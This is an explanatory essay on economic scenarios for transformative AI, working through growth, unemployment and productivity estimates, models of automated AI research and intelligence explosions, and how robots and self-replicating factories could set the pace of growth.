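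The Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, an AI company, and some of the paper's inputs come from data on how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Korinek and colleagues state that the views are their own. They do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. Readers can enter different assumptions and see the results in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*.

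The size of AI's effect depends mainly on four inputs:

- The share of tasks AI can affect, weighted by the wages people earn for doing them. It was about 14 percent in mid-2026. In the model it can't exceed 62 percent, which is all cognitive work.
- The share of the time that people actually use AI when one of these tasks comes up. Korinek and colleagues set this at 10 percent for mid-2026.
- The productivity gain each time someone uses AI for a task.
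- The automation share, which is the fraction of this use where AI does the task outright instead of helping a person do it.

Under the middle scenario's assumptions, a law firm that reviews 100 contracts uses AI for only 40 of them, although AI can help with contract review. AI reviews 30 of these alone and helps a lawyer with the other 10. Each of the 40 reviews costs about 36 percent less than before, so the same spending pays for 57 percent more reviews. The remaining 60 contracts cost as much to review as before.

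The table shows the inputs and results for the start of 2030. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would be 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
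| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The mid-2026 values come from data, though some need a lot of interpretation, and the 2030 values are assumptions. For the share of tasks AI can affect, Korinek and colleagues chose values from the low end, the middle and near the high end of an earlier study's ratings of what AI could feasibly do. For the productivity gain, they started from field trials and the experience of leading firms. McCrory and a colleague's earlier study of conversations with Claude found a much larger gain, equivalent to making people about five times as productive. The scenarios start with gains of 35 to 57 percent, about a quarter as large in logarithmic terms.

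*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) estimates that output in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in the extreme scenario, a difference of more than $30,000 for every person in the United States. Even in the substantial scenario, growth would be unusually high at 5.4 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

The substantial scenario is also close to what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, but a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied a gain of less than about 3 percent, and another quarter gave answers that implied more than 19 percent. The respondents had no special knowledge of what AI will do.

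### Employment in the scenarios

In the model, AI displaces people only from cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. Cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent from its mid-2026 level in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 21.5 percent in the extreme one. Some displaced workers move to other occupations, but even in normal times, a cognitive worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is only 17 percent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once.

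As a result, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed at the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario. The overall unemployment rate is 11.9 percent, compared with an annual peak of just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between the cognitive wage and the wage at which everyone would find work halves each year. In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent if wages adjusted at once, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent below their path without AI. If wages were very rigid, unemployment would be 15.2 percent. GDP is much less sensitive to the speed of adjustment, ranging from 29 to 37 percent above its path without AI.

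### Checking the results by hand

The effect on TFP is easy to check. A fall in the cost of a task raises TFP in proportion to the task's share of total spending. Labor receives 60 percent of income in the model, so

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × share of use × gain per task

The gain per task is in logarithms here: 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 for the three scenarios. The formula gives:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.007, or 0.7 log points
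- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3.2 log points
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14 log points

The full model gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The hand calculation nearly matches the first two, since one log point is close to one percent when changes are small. It is somewhat too high for the extreme scenario, where 14 log points is a gain of more than 15 percent. Weak links explain the difference, because tasks take up a smaller share of spending as AI makes them cheaper.

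The same formula shows why it's hard to see AI's effect in current data. With the mid-2026 inputs, the total gain since 2024 is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.3 percent of TFP. That is far too small to detect in a statistic that BEA can revise by almost a percentage point for a single quarter. The three scenarios start from nearly the same place and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The lack of a productivity surge so far is therefore weak evidence against the extreme scenario, just as one quarter of 4.3 percent growth is weak evidence for it.

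GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms also buy more equipment. Moving a task from a person to AI requires spending on computers to run the AI. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Multiplying the rise in capital by capital's share of income gives its contribution to GDP. Unemployment offsets a small part of the GDP gain.

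| Contribution to GDP by 2030, in log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Lost employment | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Total by hand, before rounding | 1.6 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Result in the full model | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

Additional capital contributes the most in every scenario, so the results depend on how easily the economy can supply it. AI also speeds up research in the model, but the faster research adds less than one percent to labor productivity by 2030.

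### How growth can reach 15 percent despite weak links

With σ at 0.5, the tasks left to people hold the economy back in this model, but growth still reaches 15.4 percent because AI takes over so many tasks so quickly. The paper's extreme scenario assumes that the share of tasks done with AI rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. During 2029 alone, AI takes on another 13 percent of the economy's tasks and more than doubles productivity at each of them. Firms also invest heavily. Together, these changes produce a large one-time increase in the level of output, most of which arrives within two or three years.

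Weak links have little effect over such a short period. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, would reduce the TFP gain in the extreme scenario by only about one percentage point. σ matters much more when machines become infinitely productive, as in the weak-link formula, than it does with a gain of 123 percent per task.

Speed is therefore the more questionable assumption. The extreme scenario requires the share of tasks done with AI to double about every nine or ten months until 2030. The substantial scenario requires a doubling every 14 months and the modest one every 28. METR's time horizons have been doubling much faster than any of these, but they measure the length of software tasks that AI can finish, not the share of the country's work that people give to it.

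The extreme scenario would meet some of the growth thresholds for transformative AI. TFP growth reaches 7.3 percent a year, well above the 3 to 5 percent implied by the definition of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The substantial scenario, at 2.3 percent, falls short. GDP growth in the extreme scenario also passes Nadella's 10 percent but stays below Cotra's 20 percent. (Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and 15.4 percent is just under 17 percent in ordinary terms.)

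Cotra's definition is about what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, but in this scenario they use it for only 60 percent of the tasks it can affect. If they used it for all of those tasks and everyone was employed, the model's equations imply that output would be about 90 percent higher than without AI. If that gain came within four years, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would be enough to bring the total to a doubling. The capital stock would have to be about 2.4 times as large as without AI, which would be hard to achieve that quickly. Still, the result suggests that AI could come close to Cotra's standard while being able to affect only half of the work people do.

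### What happens if automation stalls

The scenarios stop at the start of 2030, largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive tasks, and the assumption that machines get no better at physical work becomes less reasonable over longer periods.

In the model, if AI stopped improving and spreading at the start of 2030, growth would eventually return to about 2 percent, with output permanently higher. The return could take a few years, as the unemployed gradually found jobs and firms provided them with equipment. Once everyone who lost a job had found another, output would be about 43 percent above the path without AI, instead of 32 percent.

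AI could also keep improving without learning to do more kinds of work. The table compares these possibilities with a third, in which AI keeps spreading along the extreme scenario's path until it does all cognitive tasks. The figures come from applying the paper's equation for TFP to later years. They leave out any effect on research and assume the productivity gain per task keeps rising as fast as it does before 2030.

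| Percentage points that AI adds to annual TFP growth | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving and spreading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI improves only at the 30% of tasks it already does | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| AI also spreads to all cognitive tasks | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

In the second case, AI's contribution drops from about 6 percentage points in 2029 to 1.3 in 2030 and then keeps shrinking, even though AI improves as quickly as before. Even infinite productivity at the automated tasks would raise TFP by no more than 49 percent in total, assuming workers and capital could move freely to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti found the same pattern when they froze automation in their model of past growth.

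In the third case, growth stays high for several more years, but AI's contribution also falls as it runs out of new cognitive tasks to automate. A forecast that assumed growth would continue at its 2030 rate would be badly wrong in either case. Good robots could change this by letting AI take on physical tasks just as the cognitive ones ran out.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimated that AI would raise TFP by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. The modest scenario has the same gain over a shorter period, and the extreme scenario's gain is about 20 times as large.

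Acemoglu uses essentially the same formula as the hand calculation above. He assumes that AI can affect about 20 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it will reduce labor costs by an average of 27 percent when firms use it. With a labor share of 60 percent, this gives

0.6 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.007

The gap with the extreme scenario comes from all three inputs. Korinek and colleagues' figure is 2.5 times as high for the tasks AI can affect, 2.6 times as high for the use of AI and about 3 times as high for the gain per task. Together, these differences multiply the effect on TFP by about 19. Moderately higher estimates for each input therefore turn a barely noticeable effect into annual growth of more than 15 percent.

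Acemoglu's inputs are partly out of date. The 20 percent figure is a forecast of how much work AI will be able to affect over ten years, but by late 2025 people were already using Claude for tasks that made up 14 percent of work, and AI has improved considerably since. His 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to build a custom system for each task. A language model can do many tasks without that expense, so it may be profitable in more cases. The 27 percent is an average from early experiments with writing and customer support. Acemoglu argues that gains will be smaller in jobs where it's harder to tell good work from bad, so he lowers his estimate to roughly half a percent. METR's weaker results on judgment tasks support his argument for now.

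Acemoglu's estimate of use is harder to dismiss. Korinek and colleagues put use at only 10 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to more than double to reach even that estimate. The extreme scenario requires a sixfold rise in three and a half years. Most earlier technologies spread much more slowly, although people have taken up language models unusually quickly. If use stayed at 10 percent, even AI with all the abilities of the extreme scenario would raise TFP by only about 2 percent by 2030.

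## What happens when AI automates research before it can do everything else

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, AI adds only 0.61 percent to the economy's stock of ideas. By contrast, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy where AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth heads for infinity within six years. The two papers share an author, Anton Korinek, and use basically the same theory of how research produces ideas. The main difference is whether research improves the AI that does it.

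### How research produces ideas

In growth models, an idea is anything that lets people produce more with the same labor and equipment, such as a vaccine formula or a faster algorithm. Only one firm at a time can use a machine, but every firm can use the same idea at once. Economists often describe the growth of the stock of ideas, A, with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ / A^β

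R is research input (researchers and their equipment), and ν is a constant. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and below 1 if they duplicate some of each other's work.

Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimate that β is 3.1 for the US economy when λ is set to 1. Research input then has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent a year.

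Suppose a country permanently doubles its research input. At first, ideas accumulate twice as fast. Then they get harder to find, and growth slows to its old rate. This happens once A^3.1, where A is the stock of ideas, is twice as high as it would have been, so the stock ends up 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as large. Doubling research therefore raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate, and the gain takes many years to arrive. If ideas were growing by 1 percent a year beforehand, the gain would be only 4 percent after four years and 8 percent after ten, out of an eventual 25 percent.

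### How much research AI could do

Research consists of tasks, just as the rest of the economy does, so it has weak links of its own. An economist with a good AI model may write code in minutes but still have to wait for the Census Bureau to approve access to its data. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in this way. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones.) In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how badly the remaining tasks hold research back. If AI became infinitely productive at a share s of research tasks, it would multiply effective research input by

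1/(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, perfect AI for half of all research tasks would quadruple research input. The weak-link formula gives only a doubling for the same share. The other doubling comes from researchers moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

The table combines this formula with the equation for ideas. It assumes that σ is 0.5, λ is 1, β is 3.1 and ideas were growing by 1 percent a year before AI.

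| Share of research tasks AI does perfectly | Research input (before = 1) | Ideas after 4 years (old path = 1) | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 100 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Automating half of research would add only about 2 percentage points a year to the growth of ideas over the first decade. Automating 90 percent would more than double the stock of ideas in four years. If output kept pace, AI would meet Cotra's standard for transformative AI even though it couldn't do jobs such as nursing or bricklaying. Growth would still fall back eventually, because even a hundredfold increase in research is a one-time increase.

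The last row is also the least believable, because it requires people to make good use of a hundred times as much research at once and then turn the resulting ideas into products just as quickly.

### When better AI means more researchers

Research input jumps only once in the table, but it could keep rising if AI researchers improved AI itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers equals compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who then look for further improvements.

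The outcome depends on the return to research, λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research input doubles once. For the economy as a whole, it is 1/3.1, or 0.32. At that value, one doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.32 of a doubling, then 0.10, then 0.03, and the gains shrink toward zero after adding about half a doubling in total. At a return of 1.2, one doubling leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, and progress keeps accelerating.

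Software seems much closer to the threshold of 1 than the rest of the economy is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of the return to software research, and their central values all lie between 0.8 and 4.

Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this technological feedback loop, for example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

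Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this framework to AI and find that growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of the different loops add up to more than 1. To take an invented example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.3 would each die out alone, but together they total 1.1, so growth would accelerate. In the general case, economists put the effect of every sector on every other into a matrix and test whether its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. If it does, a balanced improvement across all sectors leads to a larger one in the next round.

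This helps explain why 5 percent automation elsewhere can matter so much in the simulation. If software research is already near the threshold, even weak links to other sectors can push the total past it. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, which have been exceptionally fast. They estimate that staff at AI companies has grown by about 140 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

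The "singularity" at the end of the six years is the date at which the equations reach infinity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. The date is better read as the latest time by which something outside the model must have slowed growth. The six-year result also depends on AI doing every task in software research, which it does not yet do, and the simulation does not predict when it will.

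### Why the 2030 scenarios show so little

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research input rises only as much as GDP does, which is about 32 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. They use 2.86 where Bloom's estimate is 3.1, which gives an eventual gain in ideas of

1.32^(1/2.86) = 1.10

or 10 percent. Most of the additional GDP arrives in 2028 and 2029, so by the start of 2030 researchers have had little time to use the larger budget. The growth rate of ideas has risen from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, but the stock is only 0.61 percent larger. A longer horizon would therefore raise the effect considerably, though not to anything explosive.

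Physical work also holds research back in these scenarios, because laboratories still need people to run experiments and build prototypes. Davidson and colleagues start instead with software research, which is done mostly on computers.

The most important difference is that in the 2030 scenarios, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI, because Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI progress in advance. They point out that the assumed productivity gain per task already includes, in effect, any gains from AI improving itself. Automated AI research may be necessary to keep up the pace that the extreme scenario assumes. The 0.61 percent figure covers only what AI adds to ideas other than improvements to AI, and Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

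The two papers don't contradict each other, so one could accept both and conclude that research automation will add little to growth before 2030 and a lot soon afterwards, if the feedback loop is as strong as recent trends suggest. There are several reasons to doubt that it is.

### How many researchers can work at once

A factory that wants to double its productivity can't do so in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires. Somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses this example to criticize the equation for ideas. With λ below 1, additional researchers help less and less, but enough of them can still make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a ceiling:

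effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that people and AI can usefully divide up)

The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of a production line would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for coordinating teams of AI agents would also raise it.

In this model, the effect of an automated research loop depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the loop works as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

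AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. First, many computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't finish any single run much sooner. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, which makes this harder. But copies can also start with the same knowledge and exchange complete records of their experiments, so AI teams may be far easier to coordinate than human ones. Trammell expects this easier coordination to produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling.

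AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous, which the ceiling does not rule out. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The objection applies mostly to dates like "within six years", which depend on a quantity economists have barely studied. They could learn more by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

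Ord identifies a related limit, the "generation time", which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. An infinite number of generations would then fit into two years, which is how a model reaches infinity by a fixed date. But if training and testing always take at least a month, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. Progress could still be extremely fast, even faster than exponential, but it would never reach a singularity.

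This matters less for growth forecasts than it might seem, because growth of 20 or 30 percent a year does not require a singularity. A research loop that stops speeding up once it produces one new generation of AI a month could still transform the economy.

### Why more efficient AI is not enough

The simple loop treats AI efficiency and capability as the same thing. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI has to improve separately in efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

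Improvements in AI efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, cheap AI labor becomes plentiful for the automated tasks, while people struggle to keep up with the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them. An explosion requires the return to research to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability.

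The return for efficiency is the easier one to calculate. The amount of useful work per unit of compute has grown by about 0.92 log points a year (a factor of 2.5), and research staff at AI companies by 0.86, so

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then removes the progress that came from more compute rather than better software, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

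Both returns exceed 1, but the return for efficiency is only slightly above it. When Tadepalli varies the inputs across the range of published estimates, both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency condition fails. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since it depends on how the ranges are chosen.

The calculation is most useful for showing that the outcome depends mainly on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because some gains appear only in very large models and researchers disagree about whether to count them. Faster growth in time horizons would make little difference. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months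 would raise the capability return to about 4.1 if nothing else changed, but the efficiency return would still be 1.07.

The capability estimate is probably too optimistic, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Choosing a promising research direction may take a person only an hour and still be beyond an AI with a time horizon of 20 hours. The model also leaves out the compute that AI companies need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. But the model may understate what superhuman researchers could do, because AI that became much better than any human at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

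### How strong the loop is so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from different data. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. They assume that the return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year. Under these assumptions, progress sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on the speedups that engineers report, the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents launched.

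The loop is therefore at about 60 percent of the necessary strength. Even so, one doubling of efficiency brings another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, and so on. A boost to AI research from outside the loop, such as more staff, therefore eventually has about 2.5 times the effect it would have had without AI's help. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, and changing a single input can reverse the conclusion. In one of the studies they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and AI progress would already be sustaining itself.

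The speedup that AI gives researchers is just as hard to pin down. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures:

- Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic reported a self-assessed gain of roughly four times with its Claude Mythos Preview model.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
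- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures all suggest that AI is speeding up research, but none of them measures by how much. People often overestimate how much time a tool saves them, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows how much AI labor the company uses, but not how much research that labor produces.

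Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic's researchers divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had the company's own models rate how far AI had automated each one. People still supervised the work. Even if Claude did its 26 percent infinitely well, research input would grow to only about 1.8 times its original level, according to Benjamin Jones's formula with σ = 0.5. The limit would be 4 times if Claude's share reached 50 percent, and 100 times if it reached 90 percent. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so slow progress today does not rule out very fast progress later.

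The kind of research that AI does matters too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the upper branches. Once it has cleared the lower branches, which happens soon, more robots of the same height don't help, and people have to pick the rest until a taller robot is built. If AI research works like this, each new model produces a burst of improvements followed by a stall, and running an agent twice does not give twice the progress.

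Much of the evidence up to the spring of 2026 fits this description. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them but did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in a series of 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent improvements, two of which saved around 1 percent each. A human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 percent and has since been used to train much larger models.

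Small improvements can still be valuable at scale. Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up an important part of the training code for Gemini by 23 percent and freed 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The improvements that agents could find in March 2026 are also a poor guide to what they can find now, because METR's time horizons should have roughly quadrupled since then if they kept their recent pace. The apple-picking model provides a better test, which is whether successive AI models start to produce inventions like Muon. If they do, one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall will disappear. If they keep finding only small fixes, the loop will depend on how many of those are left.

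### How automated research could change the interval

Faster AI research shortens the interval even without an explosion. Suppose that at the present pace AGI would arrive nine years after transformative AI. If AI made all the necessary research three times as fast, the interval would shrink to three years. But if three of the nine years were for building and testing robots, which AI couldn't speed up, the interval would be five years. As research gets faster, the unautomated part takes up more of the interval, so beyond some point adding AI researchers hardly changes the date of AGI.

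With a strong feedback loop, the interval between transformative AI and AGI could disappear or become negative, depending on how transformative AI is defined. Under Cotra's definition, AI that can automate research well enough to cause explosive growth is transformative as soon as it exists, and AGI might follow within a few years. If the definition requires growth to show up in the statistics, AGI could easily come first. In the simplest version of the model, when growth accelerates toward a singularity, its rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If technology were advancing by 3 percent a year with six years left, the rate would be only 6 percent with three years left, but 18 percent with one year left and 36 percent with six months left. Growth would look fairly ordinary for the first three years, while AI was improving fast enough to reach AGI before the economy changed much.

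The interval could also be long. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This could happen because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster, whereas judging a business strategy or a course of treatment may take years and require data that nobody has collected. AI research would then advance quickly while output per capita grew at nearly its usual rate, and neither milestone would be close. If the narrow abilities covered enough of mathematics, engineering and drug design, they might still speed up science enough to make AI transformative. People would keep doing the remaining work for a long time, and growth during the interval would depend on how quickly they could put the new ideas to use.

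## How physical work, computing power and capital set the pace

Suppose AI could do everything a person can do at a computer, but no machine could wire a house or change a dressing. METR would call this AGI because its definition covers only non-physical work, but Restrepo would not, because people would still have to do some kinds of valuable work. Nearly two in five American workers have jobs that such an AI could not take over. Under Restrepo's definition, AGI would also require capable robots, so the delay between automating cognitive work and automating physical work could account for much of the time between transformative AI and AGI.

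Reports, programs and designs would be plentiful in this economy, while plumbers, machines, buildings and power plants would be scarce. Chips might be scarce too, since AI runs on them. Former office workers could ease the shortage of physical labor by moving into manual jobs, but they can make that move only once. Factories can keep producing more robots, chips and generators, so long-run growth depends on how quickly they can do so.

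### Why physical work may take longer to automate

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that machines will take over cognitive work first, for three reasons. Important cognitive tasks, such as AI research, are less varied than physical ones. Documents and meeting notes already record how people do cognitive work, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Purely virtual tasks also avoid many real-world complications.

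Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as algebra, are often easy for them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to Restrepo's model by making α, the computation needed to replace one unit of human work, much larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, and infinite for some physical tasks. In this version of the model, whether people keep an essential physical task depends on how much computing power the world eventually has.

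If computing power levels off, people keep the task as long as

α × (human labor in the task) > maximum computing power

In this case α can be finite, because the world never has enough computers to replace everyone. If computing power grows without limit, machines eventually take over every task with a finite α, and people keep only the tasks with an infinite α, which no amount of computation could do.

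For an economy with such a task, Bara writes output as (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β. Cognitive work grows as fast as computing power, so

growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × growth of physical work

If β is one half and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 10 percent a year even if physical work does not grow. That would meet Nadella's threshold for AGI without any robots. But this formula assumes σ is 1, which means a shortage of one task never caps output. With σ below 1, growth would eventually fall to the growth rate of physical work, however fast computing power grew.

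Bara also gives a numerical example in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable. The example assumes that the world's AI chips can do 10^22 operations a year, but Bara's introduction gives that figure per second. With the corrected figure, AI could do all the cognitive work immediately and all the physical work within six years. The example also assumes an economy with only about 500,000 workers, and that physical work takes ten million times as much computation as cognitive work, while the estimates Bara cites are consistent with any ratio of a hundred or more. The general results about limited and unlimited computing power do not depend on these numbers.

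### Robots and their prices

Humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars each in the spring of 2026, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by djbinder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. Companies make few of them, with a lot of custom engineering. The robots may also lack the dexterity and intelligence for general physical work. Tesla aims to eventually sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. The series calls a production cost below $100,000 plausible, because the parts resemble those of a car.

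Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 percent a year, faster than the 15 to 20 percent the bank had earlier forecast. At 40 percent a year, the cost of a $200,000 robot would fall to $30,000 in less than four years. At 15 to 20 percent, that would take 8 to 12 years.

A $30,000 robot that could do an ordinary worker's job around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, since a year of nonstop labor (8,760 hours) at $30 an hour costs about $260,000. Demand would be enormous even if robots cost several times as much. The harder problem is making a robot that can do the job. The series assumes that advanced AI would solve this easily, and its growth rates apply only if that assumption is right.

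AI could also help people do physical work better before the robots are ready. It could watch through a camera and talk an inexperienced person through installing a heat pump. Forethought argues that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That seems too high for many jobs, because good instructions reduce mistakes and idle time but don't help anyone carry bricks ten times as fast. Even a doubling would be important, because physical work would be the main limit on economic growth.

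### How fast automated factories could multiply

*The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but no other technology improved. The answer depends on how quickly factories, mines and power plants can produce copies of themselves.

Suppose an automated factory worth $100 million makes $100 million worth of machines a year. Materials cost $30 million, and replacing worn-out equipment costs another $10 million. The owner can put the remaining $60 million into new factories, so the stock of factories grows by 60 percent a year:

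growth rate = (output − materials − wear) / capital

The series does this calculation for 398 US industries at once. Government tables list how much steel, electricity and other inputs each industry uses, what equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. The economy grows fastest when it reinvests all of its output and its mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate. Economists call this maximum rate the von Neumann growth rate.

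The table shows how long the economy would take to double once it had this mix. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Years for the economy to double | Equipment used as much as now | Equipment used around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot bodies cost $30,000 and AI needs data centers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
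| New equipment takes 1 month to start working and new buildings take 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even the slowest of these economies grows by about 26 percent a year, which is within Cotra's range for transformative AI.

The price of robots makes little difference to growth. If robots and computing power both cost ten times as much, the economy in the second row would still double in 2.1 years at current equipment use. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of the economy and data centers are 0.5 percent, while construction rises from 4.7 percent to 19.5 percent and machinery from 1.1 percent to 17.1 percent.

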